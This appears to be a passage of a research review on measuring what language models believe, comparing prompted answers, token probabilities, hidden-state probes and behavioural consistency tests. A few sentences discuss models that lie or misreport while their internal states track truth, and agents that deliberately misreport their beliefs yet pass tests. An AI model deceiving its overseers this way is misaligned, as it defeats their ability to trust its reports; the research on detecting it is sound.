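Hu and Frank found that the gap between the two kinds of test was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, extended the comparison to 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They compared string probabilities, which are the probabilities a model gives to whole sentences, with answers to eight prompts about grammar. To avoid reading the wrong token, they placed the stem "My answer is" before the scored position. String probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate for the rest.

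Both methods were accurate, but they agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa (a two-rater relative of Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.25. Two methods that each pick the right sentence in 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of pairs if their errors were unrelated. With a kappa of 0.25 for right and wrong answers, they would agree on 86.5% of pairs and share only about a third of their errors.

Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's prompted answers report its own probabilities. They correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own string probabilities and with those of other models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. A model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a model that differed only in seed. This weakens the idea that a prompted answer is a noisy copy of the string probability. Prompted answers also become more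 accurate than string probabilities in large models, which should not happen if they are noisy copies.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on how stress changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend and nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The test had 282 such pairs and marked stress in eight ways, such as capitals, bold and italics. Comparing string probabilities scored above chance for every model and higher than prompting for the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which of two sentences was better scored much higher than comparing probabilities, reaching 95.3% in the 31-billion-parameter model.

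Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce bold or capital letters unprompted, so both sentences of a pair are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is noisy. A prompt puts the sentences in the input, where it doesn't matter whether the model would write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols around the stressed word. Accuracy fell for both methods, but more for string probabilities, and the number of cases in which a forced choice did significantly better rose from five to twelve.

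Pasternak compares string probability to producing language and prompting to understanding it, and treats the two methods as complementary. The experiment covers one area of grammar. Pasternak suggests testing plainly false statements next, because models may also be unlikely to write them. That matters for tests of belief, which nearly always compare a true statement with a false one.

### One answer in several wordings

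A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, even when several strings express the same belief. All wordings of an answer compete for the same fixed total of probability, so a well-supported answer can lose because the test lists one of its rarer wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

Take the question of which country in North America has the most people, with invented probabilities for the reply.

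| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.45 |
| USA | 0.25 |
| the US | 0.12 |
| Canada | 0.05 |
| U.S. of A. | 0.002 |
| anything else | 0.128 |

The model gives the various names for the United States, the right answer, a total probability of 0.822, about 16 times what it gives Canada. The right answer wins if the test offers "USA" and "Canada", but loses by 25 to 1 if the test offers "U.S. of A." and "Canada". Holtzman and colleagues report the same reversal in GPT-3. A consistency test that rewords the options would record a contradiction, even though the model's total probability for the United States had not changed.

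Length normalisation, the usual correction for long answers, can help here too. If "U.S. of A." takes up six tokens, its normalised score is 0.002^(1/6), or about 0.36, which is higher than the 0.05 of the single token "Canada". The method assumes that an answer's length roughly indicates how unusual its wording is. This often works, according to Holtzman and colleagues, because tokenisers tend to build vocabularies of about equally frequent tokens, so a phrase with many tokens is usually rare. But the method doesn't correct for a rare word that happens to be one token, and it overcorrects for a long phrase with a predictable ending, such as "BMW Group" in the earlier example of the Volvo bus.

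The other remedy divides by the answer's probability without the question. Since models give erratic probabilities to text with no context at all, Holtzman and colleagues keep a short neutral lead-in $x_0$, such as "the answer is:", and score each answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}$$

Suppose "Canada" has a probability of 0.005 after the lead-in alone, and "U.S. of A." has 0.00002. Dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after the lead-in alone gives scores of 10 and 100, so the right answer, "U.S. of A.", ranks first. By Bayes' rule, ranking the answers by this ratio is the same as ranking them by $P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the question given the answer. The method therefore treats all options as equally likely before the question is given.

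Dividing an answer's probability by its probability after the lead-in alone assumes that no answer is more likely to be correct before the question is read. This is reasonable for an exam, whose author chose the options, but less suitable for measuring belief, because an answer can be probable in advance for good reasons. Suppose the question is which bird is singing in a London garden, and the model gives "robin" a probability of 0.3 and "nightingale" 0.02. If their probabilities after the lead-in alone are 0.01 and 0.0002, their scores are 30 and 100, so the method picks the nightingale. The robin's advantage came partly from "robin" being a common word and partly from robins being common birds, and the division removes both effects.

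Holtzman and colleagues compared these scores on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Dividing by the advance probability gave the best result, or tied for it, on at least 62.5% of the sets for every size of model. The largest GPT-3 shows how much the choice of score matters (percentages of correct answers):

| Questions | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Divided by advance probability |
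|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| HellaSwag (choose the ending) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Each method does best on some benchmark. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings often sound odd even without the context, so a score that rewards fluent text does well. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, so correcting for common wording removes a useful clue.

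Holtzman and colleagues reversed some of the questions to show that competition between wordings caused the errors. In the original form, the model scores two explanations for why a bar closed, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed form, it starts from each explanation and scores the same words, "the bar closed", so different wordings don't compete. Rewording "3 AM" as "3:30AM" made the explanation about 55 times less probable in the original form and left the score almost unchanged in the reversed one. This is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that it explains the gains from the correction, because across eight models raw scoring gained at most 4 points from the reversal, and the largest GPT-3 lost 1.6.

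### Ranking whole statements

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tried to remove the question from factual tests. They collected 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets and had the language model gpt-oss-20b turn each one into plain statements, one per option. They ran 95 open models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on both versions. For the statements, they took the one with the lowest perplexity (the inverse of the length-normalised probability of the whole statement) as the model's answer. For the questions, they showed the model the lettered options, let it write a short reply, and extracted the answer.

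Small models often did much better when the researchers ranked the statements than when they asked the question. Ranking accuracy improved slowly with model size, levelled off well below the best prompted results, and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Prompted accuracy rose steeply with size, and it overtook ranking accuracy at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. The pattern held in each dataset, although the size at which prompting overtook ranking varied.

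On a subset of 51 models, the researchers also ran option scoring, in which the model sees the question and all the options and the software compares the probabilities of the option texts. Accuracy rose with model size, and the slope did not differ significantly from the slope for prompted answers (p = 0.58). With only 51 models, this doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and the two accuracies correlated at only 0.54 across models. Still, the result fits the point about Hu and Levy's experiment, that once the prompt contains a question and a list of options, reading probabilities instead of text doesn't restore the direct measurement.

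Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that size and instruction tuning mainly make a model better at answering according to its preferences when asked, while the preferences themselves sharpen slowly. The gap in perplexity between a model's first and second choice was usually close to zero, which they read as a sign of weak preferences.

The gap in perplexity is a poor measure of the model's preference. If two statements of 20 tokens differ in a single word, and the model makes the true word ten times as probable as the false one, their perplexities differ by only about 12%, because perplexity averages over all 20 tokens, including the 19 they share.

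The curve may also be flat because of the measure, since a statement's likelihood depends on its wording as well as its truth. A sentence that names a bee as the pollinator of some flower will tend to be more likely than one that names a bat, because bees come up more often in such sentences, and a larger model learns that regularity too. In Bondielli and colleagues' study, two language models acting as judges rated 99% of a sample of about 900 statements as keeping the meaning of the original, and in 95% of the sampled items the statements shared one template. But the words inserted into a shared template still differ, and those words cause the effect. The researchers acknowledge the problem but did not apply a correction such as dividing by the prior probability.

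Such a correction would help decide between the two explanations. If corrected statement scores rose as steeply with model size as scores from prompted answers do, the wording would explain the flat curve. The two methods also differ in that a prompted model sees all the options and can rule some out, while statement ranking processes each one alone. Until someone runs the corrected comparison, the flat curve is weak evidence that larger models know little more than smaller ones, and better evidence that raw statement likelihood is an imprecise measure of factual knowledge.

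### Probabilities as degrees of belief

Option probabilities may rank the answers correctly and still be a bad measure of how strongly the model believes them. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* with prompts that state the odds. In one, someone draws a marble blindly from 98 blue and 99 red ones, and the model has to fill in its colour. The right probability for "red" is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

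For each colour word, the researchers added up the probabilities of the versions with and without a capital or a leading space, which removes the simplest kind of competition between wordings. Instruction tuning greatly raised the option mass, which for Gemma 2 9B went from 0.39 in the base model to 0.99. But tuning also concentrated the probability on one option far more than the stated odds justified.

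A defender of reading token probabilities can argue that a model forced to name one colour does best to name the likelier one every time, so 99.7% reflects a sensible guess and doesn't show what odds the model assigns. This explains GPT-4o's answer in the marble example, but not why GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour the prompt mentioned first, or why Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. For those models, swapping the two colours in the prompt would change the apparent degree of belief even though the number of marbles stayed the same.

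## The case for reading hidden states

A language model turns its final hidden state into token probabilities in one fixed step. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, and the token's score is the weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. For a yes-or-no question, the gap between the two scores is therefore a single weighted sum,

$$m = u \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the weights for "Yes" and "No". Training sets these weights to predict text in general, not to separate true statements from false ones. A probe also computes a weighted sum, but the researcher can choose its weights for that purpose and can apply it to an earlier layer. Supporters of probes therefore argue that a model may hold information about the truth that neither its text nor its probabilities express.

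*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. Either model could still keep track of what is true, because truth is useful for many tasks. The paper also considers an agent trained on a game such as Diplomacy, in which players gain by lying. The agent's statements would be unreliable, but its hidden states might still differ between lies and honest statements.

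### A probe without labels

Contrast-consistent search, the method Burns and colleagues propose, trains a probe without labels for which statements are true. It searches the hidden states for a direction consistent with the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The researcher writes each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once answered "No" ($x^-$), for example "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question with "No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the hidden state at the last token of each. The two states differ because one text is true and the other false, and because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and the average of all the "No" states from each "No" state.

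The probe then maps each adjusted state to a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. Its weights are those that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second, confidence, is zero when at least one of them is 0. Four invented cases show why the method needs both terms.

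| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could return 0.5 for everything. With the confidence term alone, it could return 0 for everything.

To answer a question, the researcher averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

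$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

The loss doesn't change if $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ swap values, so a probe for falsehood scores as well as a probe for truth. Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation did use labels. They also describe how one could, in principle, choose between the interpretations without labels.

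Contrast-consistent search was tested on ten sets of questions with six models that predate chat assistants. One of the six had already trained on most of the test sets, so the averages cover the other five. The method got 71.2% of answers right. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers got 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made the two answers equally frequent. A probe trained with labels got 83.7%.

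Part of the method's appeal was its stability. The researchers worded each set of questions in about nine ways, and the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings was 3.2 points for the probe and 6.1 for the adjusted probabilities. This is limited evidence of consistency, because two wordings with the same accuracy can still produce different answers to many questions.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to try to make the models imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, accuracy from the probabilities fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers saw similar behaviour when the questions in the prefix had right answers, and they suggest that the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. The result may therefore not show the model giving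 answers that it represents as wrong. When the probe used hidden states from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the output, the prefix lowered its accuracy too, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Consistency by construction

The loss penalises any pair whose two numbers don't add up to 1, so a low rate of contradiction on such pairs shows that the training worked. We can't conclude from it that the model's beliefs are coherent.

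The averaging step guarantees consistency under negation. Swapping the two texts changes $\tilde p$ to exactly $1 - \tilde p$ whatever the probe's weights are, so even a probe with random weights would pass this negation test. In the last row of the table, the probe scores both answers as true, but the averaged scores are 0.625 for "Yes" and 0.375 for "No", which add up to 1.

Labelled probes can have the same property. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, average in this way for every probe they study. They also fit one labelled probe, with no offset, to the difference between the two hidden states. Swapping the two texts reverses the sign of the difference, so the probe's two outputs must add up to 1. To learn about the model, a tester needs to measure a kind of consistency that the probe did not learn and the arithmetic does not guarantee.

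Schouten and colleagues tested whether a probe's scores are consistent with context, which the training loss does not require because it has no term relating two different statements. They placed a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" before a hypothesis such as "The children are wet" and measured how the probe's score for the hypothesis changed. In versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the scores generally responded to the premise, though premises that should have made no difference often changed them too.

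They also shifted the model's internal representation of the premise along the direction the probe had found, and checked whether the hypothesis's score changed with it. The results suggest that the direction is one of the things the model uses to draw the inference. This test matters because a probe can pick up a pattern in the hidden states that has no influence on what the model does.

### Truth is not the only consistent feature

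Burns and colleagues assumed that few features of a text other than truth would be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k, can be consistent in this way. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it does not, and set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

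The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this as well. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews when applied to hidden states from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly in a substantial number of runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

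A more realistic version added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it's positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify a model's own beliefs, since representing what each person thinks would help a model process text by many people.

The consistency term may also contribute little to the method's success. When Burns and colleagues instead used the direction along which the differences between paired states vary most, they got 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for the full method. Most of the accuracy seems to come from pairing the texts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) builds on this kind of analysis by recasting the search as an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation for finding the main directions in a set of data. The results give a rough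 idea of how well the pairs isolate a single feature. That could help a researcher notice a competing feature such as Alice's opinion, but it would not identify which feature is the truth.

These objections apply to probes that learn without labels. Labelled probes avoid this ambiguity because the labels define what they are trained to detect. Most of the recent arguments that models contain information their answers don't reveal rely on labelled probes.

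### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues gave the claim a definition that researchers can test. It is the count of correctly ranked pairs from the Volvo B58 example, written as a share. For any scorer, meaning a procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number, the model's knowledge of a fact is

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

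Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is the scorer. The full definition averages $K_q$ over every wording of the question. A model has perfect knowledge of the fact if it ranks every pair correctly under every wording.

External scorers may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scorers may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal scorer ranks answers better than every external one, by a margin too large to be chance. To show this, a researcher needs only one good probe but has to rule out every scorer that uses the probabilities alone.

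Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For every question, the model wrote its most probable answer and then sampled 1,000 more. The reference answer was missing from these for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong, with over 99% accuracy on 1,080 hand-labelled examples.

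The probe was trained on 2,000 separate questions, nearly all of which the model could answer. For each question, the researchers got one right and one wrong answer by sampling the model's answers with much more randomness. If a probe is instead trained on whatever a model happens to answer, most right answers come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't. The probe may then learn to detect whether the model can answer a question, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. There is a separate dispute over whether the labels give the probe an unfair advantage.

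The external scorers were the probability of the full answer, its length-normalised version, and P(True). The probe ranked answers better than all three for every model and every type of question, and each difference was statistically significant. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best external scorer, a relative gap like that between 0.50 and 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

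P(True) was the best external scorer in every setting, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Asking a model to judge an answer therefore reveals more of its knowledge than measuring how likely it is to write that answer. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the probabilities of two letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. A fixed preference for "A", like the letter bias that affects exam questions, would not change how P(True) ranks the candidate answers to a question, because it would raise all their scores.

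For cost reasons, the study used only one wording of each question, although the definition requires all of them. It therefore measures how well a scorer ranks answers, not whether the scorer stays consistent when the question is reworded. It partly covers rewording of the answers, because "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both have to outrank every wrong answer. But a probe that ranks the answers perfectly after "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" might still fail after "Who makes the Volvo B58?"

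### Answers the model never wrote

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample. Under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

Luck could produce a few such cases. A scorer that guesses would rank the true answer first about once in 21 tries against 20 wrong candidates, and more often against fewer. But the cases are still hard to explain through the model's output. An answer with a 0.3% chance on each draw would appear at least once in 95% of runs of 1,000 draws, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

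The researchers tested how useful the probe's information was by having each scorer pick one answer per question from the 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method of choosing the answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Highest full-answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
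| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |

The last row shows how much the models lose because the right answer never comes up. It is not a usable method, since it requires knowing the answer in advance.

Gemma had a much larger gap between internal and external knowledge than Llama, yet it gained one point when the probe chose its answers, while Llama gained more than three. The ranking score rises with every pair of answers in the right order, but the probe chooses a right answer only if it ranks one first. A large percentage of hidden knowledge may therefore mean a modest number of facts that can be extracted.

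### Hidden from which readout?

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scorers, so another might do as well as the probe. They did not try correcting an answer's probability by dividing it by the answer's probability without the question, or letting the models reason before answering.

Reasoning can help models recall even simple facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose written reasoning can be switched on and off. The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and counted a question as reachable if any answer was right. With reasoning on, more questions were reachable for every model and both sets of questions, in some cases nearly twice as many.

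Part of the gain from reasoning did not depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Most of the rest of the gain came from related facts that the model recalled before answering.

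These results support the claim that models hold facts they don't normally produce, but weaken the claim that only a probe can reach them. The study did not run a probe or test the three earlier models, so we don't know how many of the facts in the 9% those models would produce with reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing writing an answer with recognising one. It finds that models can recognise answers to reversed questions (asking for A given B after learning B from A) that they can't produce. That recognition shows up in the model's output, so measuring it doesn't require access to hidden states.

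Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make the most direct challenge to reading answers in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3 models whether conclusions followed from lists of premises, using 600 valid conclusions and 600 made invalid by an edit. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" all 1,200 times, even when the options were reversed, so a reordering test would rate it perfectly consistent. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

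The gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also contained most of this information. "YES" always had the higher score, but its lead was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887). Counting an answer as "YES" only when its lead exceeded a threshold, which the researchers estimated on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage in AUC was 0.076 for this model and only 0.008 for the one with 8 billion parameters.

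A wrong threshold can't explain the 40% gap, however, because ranking answers to one question requires no threshold. The contrast more likely comes from the tasks. In the logic test, the model works from premises in its prompt, while the questions about spouses and record labels depend on obscure facts from training. The evidence that probes find information that probabilities miss is therefore stronger for recalling facts than for judging arguments. Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe given only the conclusions still reached 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises, so it was partly detecting which conclusions sounded plausible.

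### Grammar and probability

Linguists have a similar reason to look beyond probabilities, because an ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one. People probably write "The key to the cabinets are on the table" more often than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models represent grammaticality separately from likelihood. The researchers copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each copy by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

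The probe did better than the sentences' length-normalised probabilities on three English grammar tests that linguists had built by hand, although it had not been trained on those kinds of errors. It also transferred to other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the English-trained probe had an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. Probability did better when the test compared two nearly identical sentences, and on the Dutch pairs it beat the probe in all four models tested. This fits the earlier evidence that minimal pairs cancel out the effects of length and rare words.

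The two scores were only moderately related, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.47 across models and tests (1 means both scores put the sentences in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated). When Wang and colleagues added a sentence's probability to the probe's inputs, the probe did not consistently perform better. A second probe could predict much of the variation in probability from the hidden states ($R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.73), so the first probe probably already had access to any information in the probability that was useful for judging grammar.

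This is good evidence that hidden states can encode a distinction that string probability does not capture clearly. It is weaker evidence about factual belief. String probability beat the probe by a wide margin on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, a task closer to a test of belief. The researchers expected and welcomed this because they had trained the probe to detect grammar. A probe trained on plausibility might do better, but they did not build one.

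## The case for inferring belief from many outputs together

People who argue for text, probabilities or hidden states each pick one measurement and treat the others as distorted versions of it. A fourth view is that all of these measurements are evidence of a belief, which is whatever state best explains and predicts a model's many responses, including its choices. People judge each other's beliefs this way too. If someone calls a bridge safe but drives twenty miles to avoid it, both their words and the detour are evidence of what they believe.

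Philosophers call this position interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Goldstein and Lederman's definition, which in simplified form is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. A single contradiction is then evidence against a belief but doesn't disprove it, because a stable state can still produce noisy answers.

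### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fails for a language model, which can't collect the money and may have no preference for it. But researchers can see every number a model computes, change one and run the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the model for a representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes.

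A candidate representation has to meet four conditions. The failures in the table are invented.

| Condition | What the state must do | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark true claims as true and false ones as false, in areas the model should know | It marks most textbook facts as false |
| Coherence | Give verdicts that fit together | It marks both "Canberra is the capital" and its negation as true |
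| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | It separates true from false claims about cities but not about chemistry |
| Use | Help determine the model's output | Altering it changes nothing that the model writes |

Herrmann and Levinstein treat the conditions as matters of degree. The better a state meets them, the more useful it is to call that state a belief. They accept that language models may have no state that meets the conditions well.

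Each condition rules out cases that the others allow. The probe that learned Alice's opinion about film reviews was coherent, since it never labeled a review both positive and negative, but it was inaccurate. A probe can be accurate and coherent but still fail the use condition. Researchers can check accuracy only where they already know the right answers. On a disputed question, they have to assume that a state that tracked the truth elsewhere still does so.

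### The circularity problem

Suppose a researcher tries three readouts of the same model, keeps the one whose answers are most consistent, and reports that the model has consistent beliefs. This reasoning is circular because the researcher chose the readout for its consistency. If coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, choosing the most coherent readout assumes that the model has coherent beliefs and that this readout measures them.

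A useless readout can also win such a contest, for example one that returns 0.5 for every statement.

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give a clear example of a method exposed to this problem. They measure the incoherence of a set of probability estimates $q_1, \dots, q_n$ as the distance to the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability:

$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

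Here $\ell$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. For a statement and its negation, with $\ell(p,q) = 2(p-q)^2$, the formula reduces to the consistency term of contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' probe that learns without labels. The invented probe gave 0.95 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.70 to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.625 and 0.375, which Burns and colleagues' averaging step also returns.

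Hess and Levine reason that beliefs should be functions of the hidden state that obey the laws of probability, so they propose training probes to minimise this incoherence over many layers, rewordings and related claims. Using more claims adds rules that the probes must satisfy. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to that of "rainy". The extra rules exclude more probes that track something other than belief. But as with Burns and colleagues' probe, the training rewards coherence, so the probes' coherence is not evidence about the model.

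A theorem by Predd and colleagues, which the paper builds on, shows why repaired coherence proves little. For any incoherent set of probabilities, the nearest coherent set scores better whatever happens, provided the distance matches the scoring rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 that Canberra is the capital and 0.70 that it isn't. Under squared error, where lower is better, the penalty is 0.49 if Canberra is the capital and 0.99 if it isn't. Repair reduces these penalties to 0.28 and 0.78. The improvement comes from arithmetic alone, so a random number generator's incoherent forecasts would improve in the same way.

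Probes that remain incoherent after training, with a large $L^*$, are also ambiguous. Hess and Levine suggest that beliefs, where they exist, come from a bundle of internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. The model may have no belief about the matter, or the probes may have found the wrong rules of thumb. More coherence testing won't distinguish these two explanations. Evidence that wasn't used to choose the readout, such as the model's later behavior, helps.

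### Checking a stated probability against decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) turned the use condition into a test that needs no access to hidden states. GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout were given four medical tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in small children. Each task had 200 patients, and each model was tested five times on every patient. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, so that the stated probability could not influence the decision, it received the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

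The researchers then ran two tests, neither of which requires knowing the model's preferences. The first compares the model's decisions across patients to whom it gave the same probability of illness, such as 30%. If that number captures all the model's information about their illness, its decisions should be unrelated to who is actually ill. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears, the decisions contain information that the number leaves out. The second test checks whether the model chooses actions suited to an ill patient more often as its stated probability rises.

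All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from that probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15.2% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, though the margin of error included zero for two of those three. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive, and Llama on fever failed.

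An agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the first test, because neither its numbers nor its actions depend on the illness. An agent that passes both tests behaves, on those patients, like some nearly rational agent whose belief is the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues describe passing both as closer to failing to falsify the agent's report than to proving it, and note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass.

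Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a model with a single stable belief can fail it. Suppose a model's internal estimate for a patient is 0.30, but random sampling leads it to state 0.20 in one conversation and 0.40 in another. Its decision, made in a separate conversation, depends on the same estimate with different noise, so the decision contains information that one stated number lacks, and the model fails the test.

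The study also measured probabilistic coherence. If a model estimates that half the patients have high blood pressure, and that the risk of disease is 30% for them and 10% for the rest, it should estimate the overall risk at 20%. The models' estimates typically deviated from this rule by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A tester who picked the most coherent source of probabilities could therefore miss the one that best matched the model's decisions.

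### One number behind sixteen answers

If each answer is a noisy reflection of a belief, we can collect many answers and infer the belief from all of them. One way is to average the readouts, but the result depends on the type of average. Suppose the written reply, option scoring and a probe assign a statement probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.99. One of the two distance measures that Hess and Levine compare would merge these into 0.83, the plain mean. The other would give 0.92, from the geometric mean of the odds. Either formula can give more weight to a better readout, but someone has to supply the weights.

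Smolin and Wilder estimate them from the data. Their September 2026 study, unlike the medical study, which Wilder also worked on, does not assume that a stated probability is the belief. It uses 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, the model decides whether a patient needs a test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a secret enemy, and judges whether a given player is the werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Each case has 16 separate prompts.

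| Kind of prompt | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | Give a number between 0 and 1 |
| Coarse judgement | 2 | Choose a point on a scale, or one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | For example, vote to eliminate the player or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Act if the probability is above a given value |
| Decision with error costs | 4 | Act, given that a missed case costs, say, twice as much as a false alarm |
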